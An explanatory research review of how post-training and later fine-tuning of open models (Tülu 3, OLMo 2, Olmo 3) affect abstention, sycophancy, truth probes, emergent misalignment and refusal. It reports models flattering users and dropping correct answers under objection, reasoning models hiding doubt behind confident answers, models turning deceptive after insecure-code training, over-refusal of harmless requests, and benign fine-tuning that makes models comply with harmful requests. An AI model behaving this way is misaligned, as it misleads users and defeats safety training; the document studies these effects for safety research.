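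Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to compare the Tülu 3 model from each post-training stage with its base model. SFT and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, including those with unknown answers or false premises. Some of this improvement is on questions similar to those in Tülu 3's training data, because both the training data and AbstentionBench include parts of CoCoNot.

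Post-training made the model worse at noticing when a problem lacks necessary information, mostly during SFT. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the SFT data contain too few such problems. The maths data could also be a cause. Maths problems make up over a third of the examples, and presumably nearly all of them have a solution, so the model may learn to try to solve every maths problem it sees. Retraining without the maths data, as Lambert and colleagues have done for other tests, would show whether abstention recovers.

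RLVR then reduced abstention further. The reward explains why this could happen. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earns 10 points, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If the model has a chance $p$ of guessing correctly, a guess earns $10p$ points on average, so guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer cost $c$ points, guessing would pay only when

$$10p - c(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{10+c}$$

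With $c = 10$, the model would do better to admit ignorance whenever its chance of being right was below one half. Someone reproducing the recipe could make this change in a few lines of code, but the training data would also need to include some unsolvable problems.

### Confidence

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on confidence. It measured the probability that 13 models, including every stage of OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, assigned to each option in multiple-choice questions. Post-training made the gap between the two most probable options two to twenty times as large, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. For OLMo 2, the gap grew at every stage. For Tülu 3, it grew during SFT and DPO and then stayed the same.

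On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the median probability that the released models assigned to their top answer was between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. This suggests overconfidence but does not prove it, because a perfectly calibrated model can also have a median confidence above its accuracy. For example, suppose a model assigns probability 1.0 to the correct answer on 60 per cent of four-option questions, and guesses on the rest, assigning 0.25 to each option. It is perfectly calibrated, with a median confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 70 per cent. Measuring calibration requires grouping the answers by confidence and comparing each group's confidence with its accuracy.

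### Two ways of giving in to the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or adopt their views at the expense of the truth. Researchers often attribute it to preference training, because people like answers that agree with them. With the published Ai2 models, researchers can check this explanation one training stage at a time.

Yao and colleagues distinguish between a user suggesting an answer before the model has given its own, for example with "I think the answer is B," and a user objecting to an answer the model has already given.

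To measure the effect of a suggestion, they use the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer $a$ and the suggested answer $b$:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(b)$$

The push is the amount by which the suggestion shrinks this gap. The model switches to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to its own answer and 25 per cent to the suggested one, so its gap is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$. After post-training, the probabilities are 90 and 3 per cent, and the gap is $\log 30 \approx 3.4$. A push of 1.5 would change the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's. Counting changed answers would therefore make the post-trained model look less sycophantic, even though the push was the same and the model was only more confident in its original answer.

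Suggestions already influenced every base model, and a professor's did so more than those of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Post-training mostly preserved this order. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each base model and its released descendants on four datasets, and the direction agreed in 196 of 200 cases. This kind of deference therefore comes from pretraining.

When the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model dropped correct answers more often than its base model, even for answers with equally large gaps. The behaviour was present after SFT. In Tülu 3 it was strongest at that stage and DPO weakened it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

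Suggesting a specific alternative had a stronger effect. The post-trained models changed between 12 and 52 per cent of their correct answers when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and between 61 and 100 per cent when it came as a reply. OLMo 2 changed even its most confident answers, whereas a model that weighed the user's remark as evidence would change those less often than its guesses.

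### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy is present before preference training. They tested Tülu 3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3 on three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct maths or medical answer under increasingly forceful objections. The Perez test measures how often a model adopts a user's stated opinion, where 50 per cent is neutral. ELEPHANT measures excessive validation and evasive advice in answers about personal problems.

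| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, the models in all three families already had at least 92 per cent of their score after preference training. On ELEPHANT, SFT clearly produced most of the increase. The percentage is less informative on the other tests. SFT lowered Olmo 3's SycEval score, so the remaining 60.5 is not evidence that SFT taught the behaviour. On the Perez test, 50 is neutral, so the excess over 50 is a better basis for comparison. For Olmo 3, this excess was 29.6 points after SFT and 43.5 in the final model, so only about two thirds of it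 was present after SFT. Most of the rest came from reinforcement learning, not from DPO.

The high SycEval scores of the base models also seem to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly stand by their answers. SycEval uses written answers and objections that cite reasons and sources, while Yao and colleagues measured the probability of a single letter after a bare objection. Base models also often produce malformed conversations, which makes any measurement of them less reliable.

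Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about equally on average, but Olmo 3 was trained on 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The highest-scoring examples often contained words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone. Adding the direction to Olmo 3's activity made its answers more sycophantic by only 0.8 points out of 100, with a standard error of 3.4. For that model at least, the scores are weak evidence about which data cause sycophancy.

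### How a pair of teachers made Olmo 3 more agreeable

Retraining gives stronger evidence about Olmo 3 than either comparison. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Olmo 3 7B Instruct had answered correctly and objected to its answers in 11 ways, some much more forceful than others. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. RLVR made little difference.

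Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with only part of the data. The pairs in which Qwen 3 32B's answer is always preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B's produced a rate of 35 per cent alone. The pairs rated by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the original increase. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers were always preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The prompts and answers were the same, so the change must come from which model's answers the training favoured.

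Qwen 3 32B itself gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. The mathematics of DPO suggests how this habit could spread. If every preferred answer comes from a model $C$ and every rejected one from a model $R$, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\,(p_C/p_R)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. Putting this into the formula for the best model under a given reward yields

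$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training makes an answer more probable if $C$ is more likely than $R$ to give it, whatever the reason. The formula describes ideal training on the prompts in the data, and actual training only approximates this ideal. But if the student also becomes more like $C$ and less like $R$ on other prompts, it will pick up the difference in how they respond to objections.

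Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the teachers' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2 = 0.76$). Six other preference-pair training methods had at least as strong an effect as DPO. Plain SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate by less than half as much, which fits the idea that the contrast between the answers matters.

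Because the dataset is published, outsiders can retrain on it, and doing so revealed a problem that inspecting the data would not have. Only 4 per cent of the examples are conversations with several turns, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In those, both answers accept the correction, and the preferred one is simply better written. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs had little effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a similar search, using a judge and several sycophancy detectors, that also found almost no sycophancy in the preference data.

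The experiments also show that the behaviour transfers to another base model. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during its own DPO stage, in which GPT-4o rated answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues took the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and ran DPO with the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs instead, its rate of giving in more than doubled. They got the same result when they kept the Tülu 3 prompts and had the two Qwen models write new answers. Outsiders who reuse Olmo 3's preference data should therefore expect their model to pick up some of its sycophancy.

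This explains much of the disagreement between the studies about preference training, which can raise sycophancy in one recipe and lower it in another, depending on whose answers it contrasts. The size of the effect also depends on the test. On SycEval, which uses more forceful objections, Olmo 3's sycophancy rises by only 3.3 points during DPO, perhaps because the model already agreed with the objections so often before then.

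The 1,000 questions were easy enough for every model in the study to answer, including some very small ones, so the rates could be higher on harder questions. A low rate is not always good, because a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly but ignore users who correct a real mistake. This failure is the counterpart of over-refusal, and a good test should include initial answers that are wrong.

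### Why a readable truth signal is not honest speech

Researchers can also use probes to look inside a model for signs of whether a statement is true. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's internal activity. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They used pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence ending in "United States Marine Corps".

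The probe error is the chance that the probe ranks a random false statement above a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5. With a million labelled examples, the error for Olmo 3 was as follows.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.072 | 0.062 |

At each size, the errors after SFT, after DPO and in the final model differed by at most 0.002. So post-training made the truth of a statement slightly easier to read from the model's activity, and SFT accounted for nearly all of the gain. The improvement was larger with only a thousand labels, where the error at 7B fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16.

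Olmo 3 7B became much more likely to abandon correct answers during DPO, although its probe error hardly changed. A probe can therefore extract the information needed for a true answer just as well as before, even as the model's answers get worse. The probe learns to extract this information from outside labels, but the model need not use it when choosing its next word.

Wu and Wei's data for a second probe support the same conclusion. They put each false claim into a conversation in which the user states it and the assistant agrees. For Qwen 2.5 models with at least 14 billion weights, the probe could separate agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones with an error of 0.05 or less. This shows that while a model processes a flattering falsehood, its activity can mark the claim as false. It doesn't show a model lying, because Wu and Wei wrote the assistant's replies themselves.

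*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 study of reasoning models, describes a similar mismatch with unanswerable questions. The models' internal activity distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, but their answers often didn't indicate that a problem had no solution.

A truth probe is also a limited measure of what a model represents, because its labels come from a database of facts about the world. If a model has learned a false date and its activations mark that date as true, the probe is scored as wrong even though it may have read the model correctly. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from facts the model hasn't learned correctly, and a lower error can mean that the model has learned more of them.

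### Whether honesty survives later training

Training a model to reason can make it less likely to abstain when it can't answer a question. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. One was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and the other was a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. They abstained less even on maths and science questions, the subjects such models train on most. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy but left its abstention the same or worse.

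The written reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. In one example, s1 invented the missing facts and then solved the problem. A user who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect that it relied on guesses. Describing when to abstain in the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation) helped both kinds of model. These results do not cover Olmo 3 Think, which would be a natural model to test next because it also learned from DeepSeek R1's answers.

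Training on a narrow kind of deception can cause much broader misbehaviour. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, summarise the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the change, and supplying it to users who had not asked for it seems to have mattered.

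The effect also occurs in models whose weights are public. Betley and colleagues released a fine-tuned Qwen model, and another researcher repeated the training on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights. Reddy and colleagues asked both models questions unrelated to code and collected clearly misaligned answers from each. They then examined gradients, which are the changes to the weights that training on a piece of text would produce. If training on insecure code moves the weights in the same direction as training on misaligned answers, the gradients from the two should be similar.

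The comparison used 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In Mistral, a random insecure example was more similar to the misaligned answers than a random secure one was 86.5 per cent of the time. In Qwen, the figure was 60.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The link between the narrow training and the broad change is therefore clear in Mistral but weak in Qwen.

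These results do not show how often the models lie. Reddy and colleagues needed examples of misaligned answers, so they kept only the clear ones, which include harmful advice as well as deception. The post-training data for Qwen and Mistral is also private, so we cannot check what honesty training the models had before they were fine-tuned. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose post-training data is public, would allow a cleaner experiment. One could fine-tune one copy on the insecure code and another on the secure code, then test whether each copy gives in to objections, admits ignorance, and contradicts its neutral answers when put under pressure. A single honesty score would not be enough, because emergent misalignment could damage one of these behaviours and leave the others intact.

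## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

People who download an open model often train it further, for example on customer questions or medical texts. This fine-tuning is called benign if the data contain nothing harmful and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety. It can still make a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. How much refusal weakens depends on the new data, the training settings and the random seed. For the fully open OLMo 2 models, reported changes in the unsafe rate range from almost nothing to a rise of more than 45 percentage points.

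### The first reports

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early work. Qi and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models gave more harmful answers afterwards. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model can screen the training data for harmful content, but screening would not have caught this data. He and colleagues (2024) then found that the benign examples that weaken safety most tend to contain lists, bullet points or maths.

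Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of the data causes the damage or whether any further training would. They had Llama 3.2 1B answer the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained the same model on its own answers. The unsafe rate rose far less than when they trained it on the original answers. Further training alone is therefore not enough to weaken refusal much, and the new answers apparently have to differ from what the model would have written itself. The result is less certain because the paper describes its models as instruction-tuned but its download links lead to the base versions, which may have refused few requests to begin with.

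### Eight models and five harmless datasets

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on the subject, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, including OLMo 2 13B Instruct, using three instruction-style datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca's programming requests) and two task-style ones (GSM8K's school maths and MedQA's multiple-choice medical questions).

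Cao and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on each dataset, using three seeds, which gave 120 versions. Each run lasted 200 steps and covered 1,600 examples. They made the other 18 versions by fully fine-tuning two of the models on the instruction-style data. They then gave every version 288 harmful requests from HarmBench and a similar set, AdvBench. Two judge models labelled the answers and agreed on 98 per cent of them.

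The table shows the unsafe rate before and after training. Each figure after training is the middle one of the three seeds.

| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 47.2% | 44.1% | 38.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1% | 25.7% | 27.8% | 28.1% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3% | 66.0% | 50.7% | 78.5% | 24.3% | 22.6% |
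| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3% | 20.1% | 14.6% | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0% | 20.5% | 37.8% | 8.3% | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.4% | 21.5% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 2.1% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 15.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 0.7% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 81.2% | 68.8% | 78.8% | – | – |
| Qwen 3 8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1% | 44.4% | 49.3% | 61.1% | – | – |

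Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if the unsafe rate rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. That share depends on which datasets they picked, so it is a poor guide to how often fine-tuning does harm in practice. The split by type of data is more useful. Refusal weakened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on instruction-style data, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on task-style data, all of them OLMo 2 13B fine-tuned on GSM8K.

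Instruction-style data probably do more damage because they train a model to answer open-ended requests directly, and harmful requests are often open-ended too. A maths dataset mostly teaches the model how to set out a solution. After Alpaca training, Llama 3.1 8B answered a request for help with a bank robbery by starting a numbered plan, but after training on the maths dataset GSM8K it still refused.

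In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, the typical unsafe rate rose by 22 points in total, 9 of them within the first 200 examples. Someone who trains only briefly therefore cannot assume that the model's refusals are intact.

### How much the seed matters

For a given model and dataset, the highest and lowest results from the three LoRA seeds typically differed by 5 points. That figure includes many task-style runs in which hardly anything changed. For instruction-style data alone, the typical difference was about 7 points.

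Some differences between seeds were much larger. Qwen 3 14B had an unsafe rate of 10.1, 13.2 or 35.8 per cent after Code-Alpaca, depending on the seed. A research group that ran only the seed that gave 10.1 per cent would have reported that this dataset did little harm. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolly gave unsafe rates of 53.5, 68.8 and 84.4 per cent, a range of 31 points.

Fraser and colleagues found a similar problem. After the same training on Dolly, their Llama model had an unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench of 73 per cent with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Part of that gap may come from the random sampling of answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different results.

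The seed matters even more here than when someone reruns a published recipe. If one dataset appears to damage refusal twice as much as another, or one model appears twice as fragile as another, the difference may be due only to the seed.

### What changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues had suggested two possible causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against training it to be harmless. If forgetting means that the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, a probe can test for it. Cao and colleagues did this in four steps:

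1. They ran 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests through each original model and recorded its internal activity at two positions. One is the last token of the request. The other is the last token of the chat template, which is the final marker before the answer begins.
2. For each layer and position, they trained a probe to separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones.
3. They froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions of the model, using requests that the probes had not seen.
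4. They measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two kinds of request were, compared with the original model.

The third step matters because a probe trained afresh on each version could find the distinction in some new form. A frozen probe shows whether the distinction is still present in the same form as before. The distance in the fourth step is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

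where $\mu$ is the average score of each group and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores within the groups. Dividing $d'$ after fine-tuning by $d'$ before it gives the share of the separation that remains.

At the end of the request, all 138 versions kept between 97 and 113 per cent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, even one that complied with 92 per cent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusal typically kept only 38 per cent, while the others kept 87 per cent. In the weakened versions, the average scores for harmful and harmless requests were about half as far apart as before, and the scores within each group were 1.3 times as spread out. The scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests, which had stayed where they were.

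The shift also correlates with behaviour. Across all the versions, the more the unsafe rate had risen, the less separation remained before the answer (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single version, the requests that the model complied with had shifted furthest. After training on Alpaca, for example, Llama 3.1 8B complied with a request for tools that collect email addresses. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the request's score before the answer had fallen from 0.65 to 0.01, while its score at the end of the request had risen slightly.

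So the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but had become less likely to act on the distinction. Similarly, the truth probes for Olmo 3 worked as well as before while the model became more willing to abandon correct answers.

Several limitations call for caution. Training on answers changes the activity just before an answer whether or not refusal weakens. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation at that position, keeping 58 per cent in versions with weakened refusal and 72 per cent in the others. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the harm probe may partly have picked up differences in style. On requests from other sources, the versions with weakened refusal typically kept 84 per cent of the separation at the end of the request, so a little of the distinction may be lost there after all. Cao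 and colleagues did not intervene on the activity, so they cannot say whether the shift causes compliance or only accompanies it.

### Broken routing

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that fine-tuning weakens refusal by disrupting routing, their term for how a model turns the recognition of harm into a refusal. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the unsafe rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 6 to 75 per cent and of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct from 7 to 64 per cent. LoRA training on the same 100 examples did not raise either model's unsafe rate, but LoRA training on 5,000 examples raised the Llama model's to 45 per cent.

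To see where refusal is lost, the researchers decoded the Llama model's activity after each layer as if it were the last, and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal words still became stronger through the later layers, as they had in the original, but the compliance words ended up stronger.

Guo and colleagues then copied the original model's activity into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 97 per cent of the lead that refusal words had in the original, and they conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only a fixed conversion into word probabilities follows the final layer. Copying that layer's output would therefore restore nearly all of the lead whichever layer caused the change. The smaller effect of copying earlier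 layers is more informative, because it suggests that later layers in the fine-tuned model undo some of the effect of the copied activity.

They also measured curvature, which is roughly how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a given answer. In part of the last layer, the curvature for refusals grew 11-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a similar model. Weaker refusal may also partly explain this increase. The measure uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse and grows as refusal becomes less likely. But that would not explain why the increase appeared only in the last layers.

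Another result supports the idea that the model retains some of its safety training. When Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned model begin its answer with words such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, the unsafe rate fell from 86 to 35 per cent in one version and from 60 to 2 per cent in another. However, a model that has read many refusals can complete one that someone else started, whether or not it recognises that the request is harmful.

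### Learned compliance

Broken routing describes where refusal fails but not which training examples cause the failure. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cause is ordinary answers to some harmless requests that a safety-trained model wrongly refuses. Fine-tuning data often contain such answers. Training on them teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and it may then answer harmful requests too.

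They tested this with specially made data in which every request and answer was harmless but the model initially refused many of the requests. A judge rated answers to AdvBench's harmful requests from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full help with the request. After training on this data, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.82, up from 1.01. In a smaller experiment with four matched datasets, the rating rose steadily with the share of requests that the model had initially refused.

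The experiment shows that compliance can spread from harmless requests to harmful ones, but not that this happens with ordinary data. Llama 3.1 8B refused only about 3 per cent of a sample of normal Alpaca requests. At that rate, it would refuse roughly 50 of the 1,600 examples in one of Cao and colleagues' runs. When Wang and colleagues diluted their special data with nine parts of ordinary data, the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse fell from 94 to 11 per cent. So with as few refused requests as ordinary data contains, learned compliance may have only a small effect.

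Wang and colleagues' key control also failed. They kept the special requests but trained the model to refuse them, expecting it to stay safe. The model refused every harmful request, but one version also refused all of the harmless test requests and another refused two thirds of them. With so many harmless requests refused, the control could not show whether the direction of the training matters, and the researchers report the question as unresolved.

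Wang and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Cao and colleagues. After Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary Alpaca data, its answers on AdvBench had an average rating of 1.13. The lowest rating, 1, means a clear refusal, so at most 13 per cent of the answers can have been anything else. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the same model complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests after training on Alpaca. Wang and colleagues used a cleaned version of the dataset, half the learning rate and a smaller LoRA, and trained on about 1,200 examples instead of 1,600. Any of these differences could have preserved the model's refusals, but no one has tested them separately.

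### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The two accounts can both be true, because learned compliance concerns the data and broken routing concerns the model. To test how much each contributes when the data are ordinary, one could remove from Alpaca every request that the original model refuses, train on the rest and compare the result with training on the whole dataset. If learned compliance is the main cause, the model trained on the filtered data should keep most of its refusals. If it loses them anyway, something else in the data must be responsible, such as the opening style of the answers. Fraser and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because a model's own answers match both its refusals and its style.

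Accounts of what happens inside the model also differ on where the change begins. Guo and colleagues point to the last layers, but the separation in Cao and colleagues' models began to shrink between 30 and 69 per cent of the way through the network. Copying the original model's middle-layer activity into the fine-tuned model, just before the answer, would test this. If that restored refusal, the fault would arise before the last layers. Cao and colleagues' 138 versions would suit this test because they include both damaged and undamaged versions of the same models.

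Asif and Amiri (2026) offer a third view in *RefusalGuard*, that fine-tuning moves and distorts the internal patterns that produce refusal. They found this in Llama 3.1 8B after training on ten harmful examples, and benign data may work differently. But Cao and colleagues' results are compatible with a milder version of this view. Just before the answer, a new probe trained on each damaged model recovered 67 per cent of the original separation, compared with 38 per cent for the frozen probe. Some of the information had therefore changed form rather than been lost.

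### Conflicting results for OLMo 2

OLMo 2 13B was the only model in Cao and colleagues' experiment whose refusals weakened after training on GSM8K. Its unsafe rate rose from 1.0 per cent to 25.0, 24.3 and 35.8 per cent with the three seeds. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested a form of replay, but they also trained each model without it. An OLMo 2 model trained on GSM8K without replay gave harmful answers only 1.1 per cent of the time.

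| | Cao and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 13B | 7B |
| Checkpoint | Instruct, after SFT, DPO and RLVR | After SFT only |
| Training | LoRA, peak learning rate 0.0002 | No LoRA mentioned, peak learning rate 0.000002 |
| GSM8K examples | 1,600 | 7,168 |
| Harmful test requests | AdvBench and HarmBench | WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and two other sets |
| Judge | Qwen 3.8 27B, confirmed by Gemma 4 31B | WildGuard |
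| Unsafe rate before | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Unsafe rate after | 24.3–35.8% | 1.1% |

The judges probably account for little of the gap. Cao and colleagues' second judge found nearly the same rates as the first, between 23 and 35 per cent. For the 7B model before training, Fang and colleagues got 0.60 per cent with WildGuard and 0.56 per cent with Meta's Llama Guard. Judges differed by a factor of five on the same Olmo 3 answers, but the gap here is a factor of more than twenty. The 13B model's answers would still be worth reading, in case it answered harmful requests with useless step-by-step text that a judge counted as compliance. Cao and colleagues released the judges' labels but not the answers, so somebody would have to generate them again.

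The test requests do not explain it well either. WildJailbreak's disguised requests should be harder to refuse than Cao and colleagues' plain ones, but the 7B model's unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was only 2.9 per cent. The model's familiarity with WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak from its safety training could help it on those two sets, but before the GSM8K training it was even safer on the other two.

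That leaves the training, the size and the checkpoint. The learning rates differ by a factor of 100, which exaggerates the contrast because LoRA normally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. But even for full fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues used a rate ten times that of Fang and colleagues. Fang and colleagues also added the same formatting instruction to every maths problem, so their model could have learned to use the new style only when that instruction is present.

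GSM8K training also seems to have disturbed the 13B model unusually deeply. At the end of the request, the probe for length lost a quarter of its separation in this model, compared with 1 per cent in the typical version. Just before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to between 20 and 23 per cent, the lowest of any LoRA run.

OLMo 2 7B held up comparatively well, and gentle training cannot fully explain this, because the same settings weakened refusal in other models. With those settings and no replay, fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the unsafe rate of Llama 3 8B from 3.7 to 9.2 per cent and that of Mistral 7B from 37 to 51 per cent.

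The checkpoint might matter because preference training can weaken refusal before anyone fine-tunes the model, as it did in Tülu 3. OLMo 2 13B Instruct still refused nearly every plain request, but those refusals could have become easier to remove through fine-tuning. Neither study tested both checkpoints or both sizes, so their results cannot show whether the checkpoint matters.

An outside group could settle this by training the SFT and Instruct versions of both sizes with each of the two training setups. Three seeds for each of the eight combinations would make 24 short runs. The group should test every resulting model on the same requests and score the responses with the same two judges. If only Cao and colleagues' setup seriously weakened refusal, regardless of size or checkpoint, the training setup would be the cause.

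### Are refusals from open recipes more fragile?

The published recipes share features, such as their three safety datasets, that might make refusals more or less durable than those of other models. Publishing the training data cannot itself make refusals fragile, because it does not change a model's weights.

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, whether OLMo 2 13B looks robust or fragile depends on the fine-tuning dataset. In the table above, it had the fifth-largest rise of the eight models after Alpaca, the second-largest after Dolly, the seventh-largest after Code-Alpaca and by far the largest after GSM8K. After MedQA, it became slightly safer.

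Fang and colleagues' results show a different difficulty. Here are the average unsafe rates before training and after training without replay on five tasks.

| Model | Before | After | Rise in points | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | 0.60% | 0.95% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 3.73% | 6.28% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 12.39% | 16.41% | 4.0 | 1.3 |
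| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.25% | 45.54% | 8.3 | 1.2 |

OLMo 2's refusals are the most durable of the four when the change is measured in percentage points, but the second most fragile when it is measured as a multiple of the starting rate. The change in points matters more to someone deploying the model, because it measures how much extra harmful help the model gives. The multiple may be a better measure of how well the safety training holds, but it is unstable when the starting rate is as low as 0.6 per cent.

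Results averaged over only two seeds suggest that a recipe can produce excellent safety scores and still leave refusals that are easy to lose. Guo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training before fine-tuning it on the 100 Alpaca examples. The safety training reduced its unsafe rate to zero, whether they used 256 safety examples or about 10,000. After the Alpaca training, the rate was 86 per cent with 256 safety examples and 60 per cent with about 10,000, compared with 75 per cent for the model without extra safety training. For Qwen 2.5 7B, both versions with extra safety training ended up slightly worse than the original.

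Each of the two experiments includes only one fully open model, which differs from the others in both its base model and its post-training. Ai2's Tülu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would allow a better comparison, because both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. If researchers fine-tuned both on the same data with the same settings, a difference in how much refusal each lost would come from the post-training. None of these studies tested Tülu 3 or Olmo 3.

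Such a comparison would need more than three seeds. With Alpaca, the unsafe rates of Meta's model were 34.4, 47.2 and 59.0 per cent, which gives a standard deviation $s$ of about 12 points. The earlier formula for the number of prompts also works for runs, with $2s^2$ in place of the prompts' variances. For the same 80 per cent chance of detection, each model needs about 6 runs if the true difference is 20 points, and about 24 if it is 10. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of $s$, so it would be sensible to plan for more runs than these.

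Olmo 3 Think would be harder to test. Cao and colleagues tried the same training on a reasoning model, a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1. After training on the instruction-style data, the model almost stopped writing out its reasoning. A change in its unsafe rate could have come from either the lost reasoning or weaker refusal, so Cao and colleagues left it out of their main results. Olmo 3 Instruct does not have this problem and would be the better model to start with.

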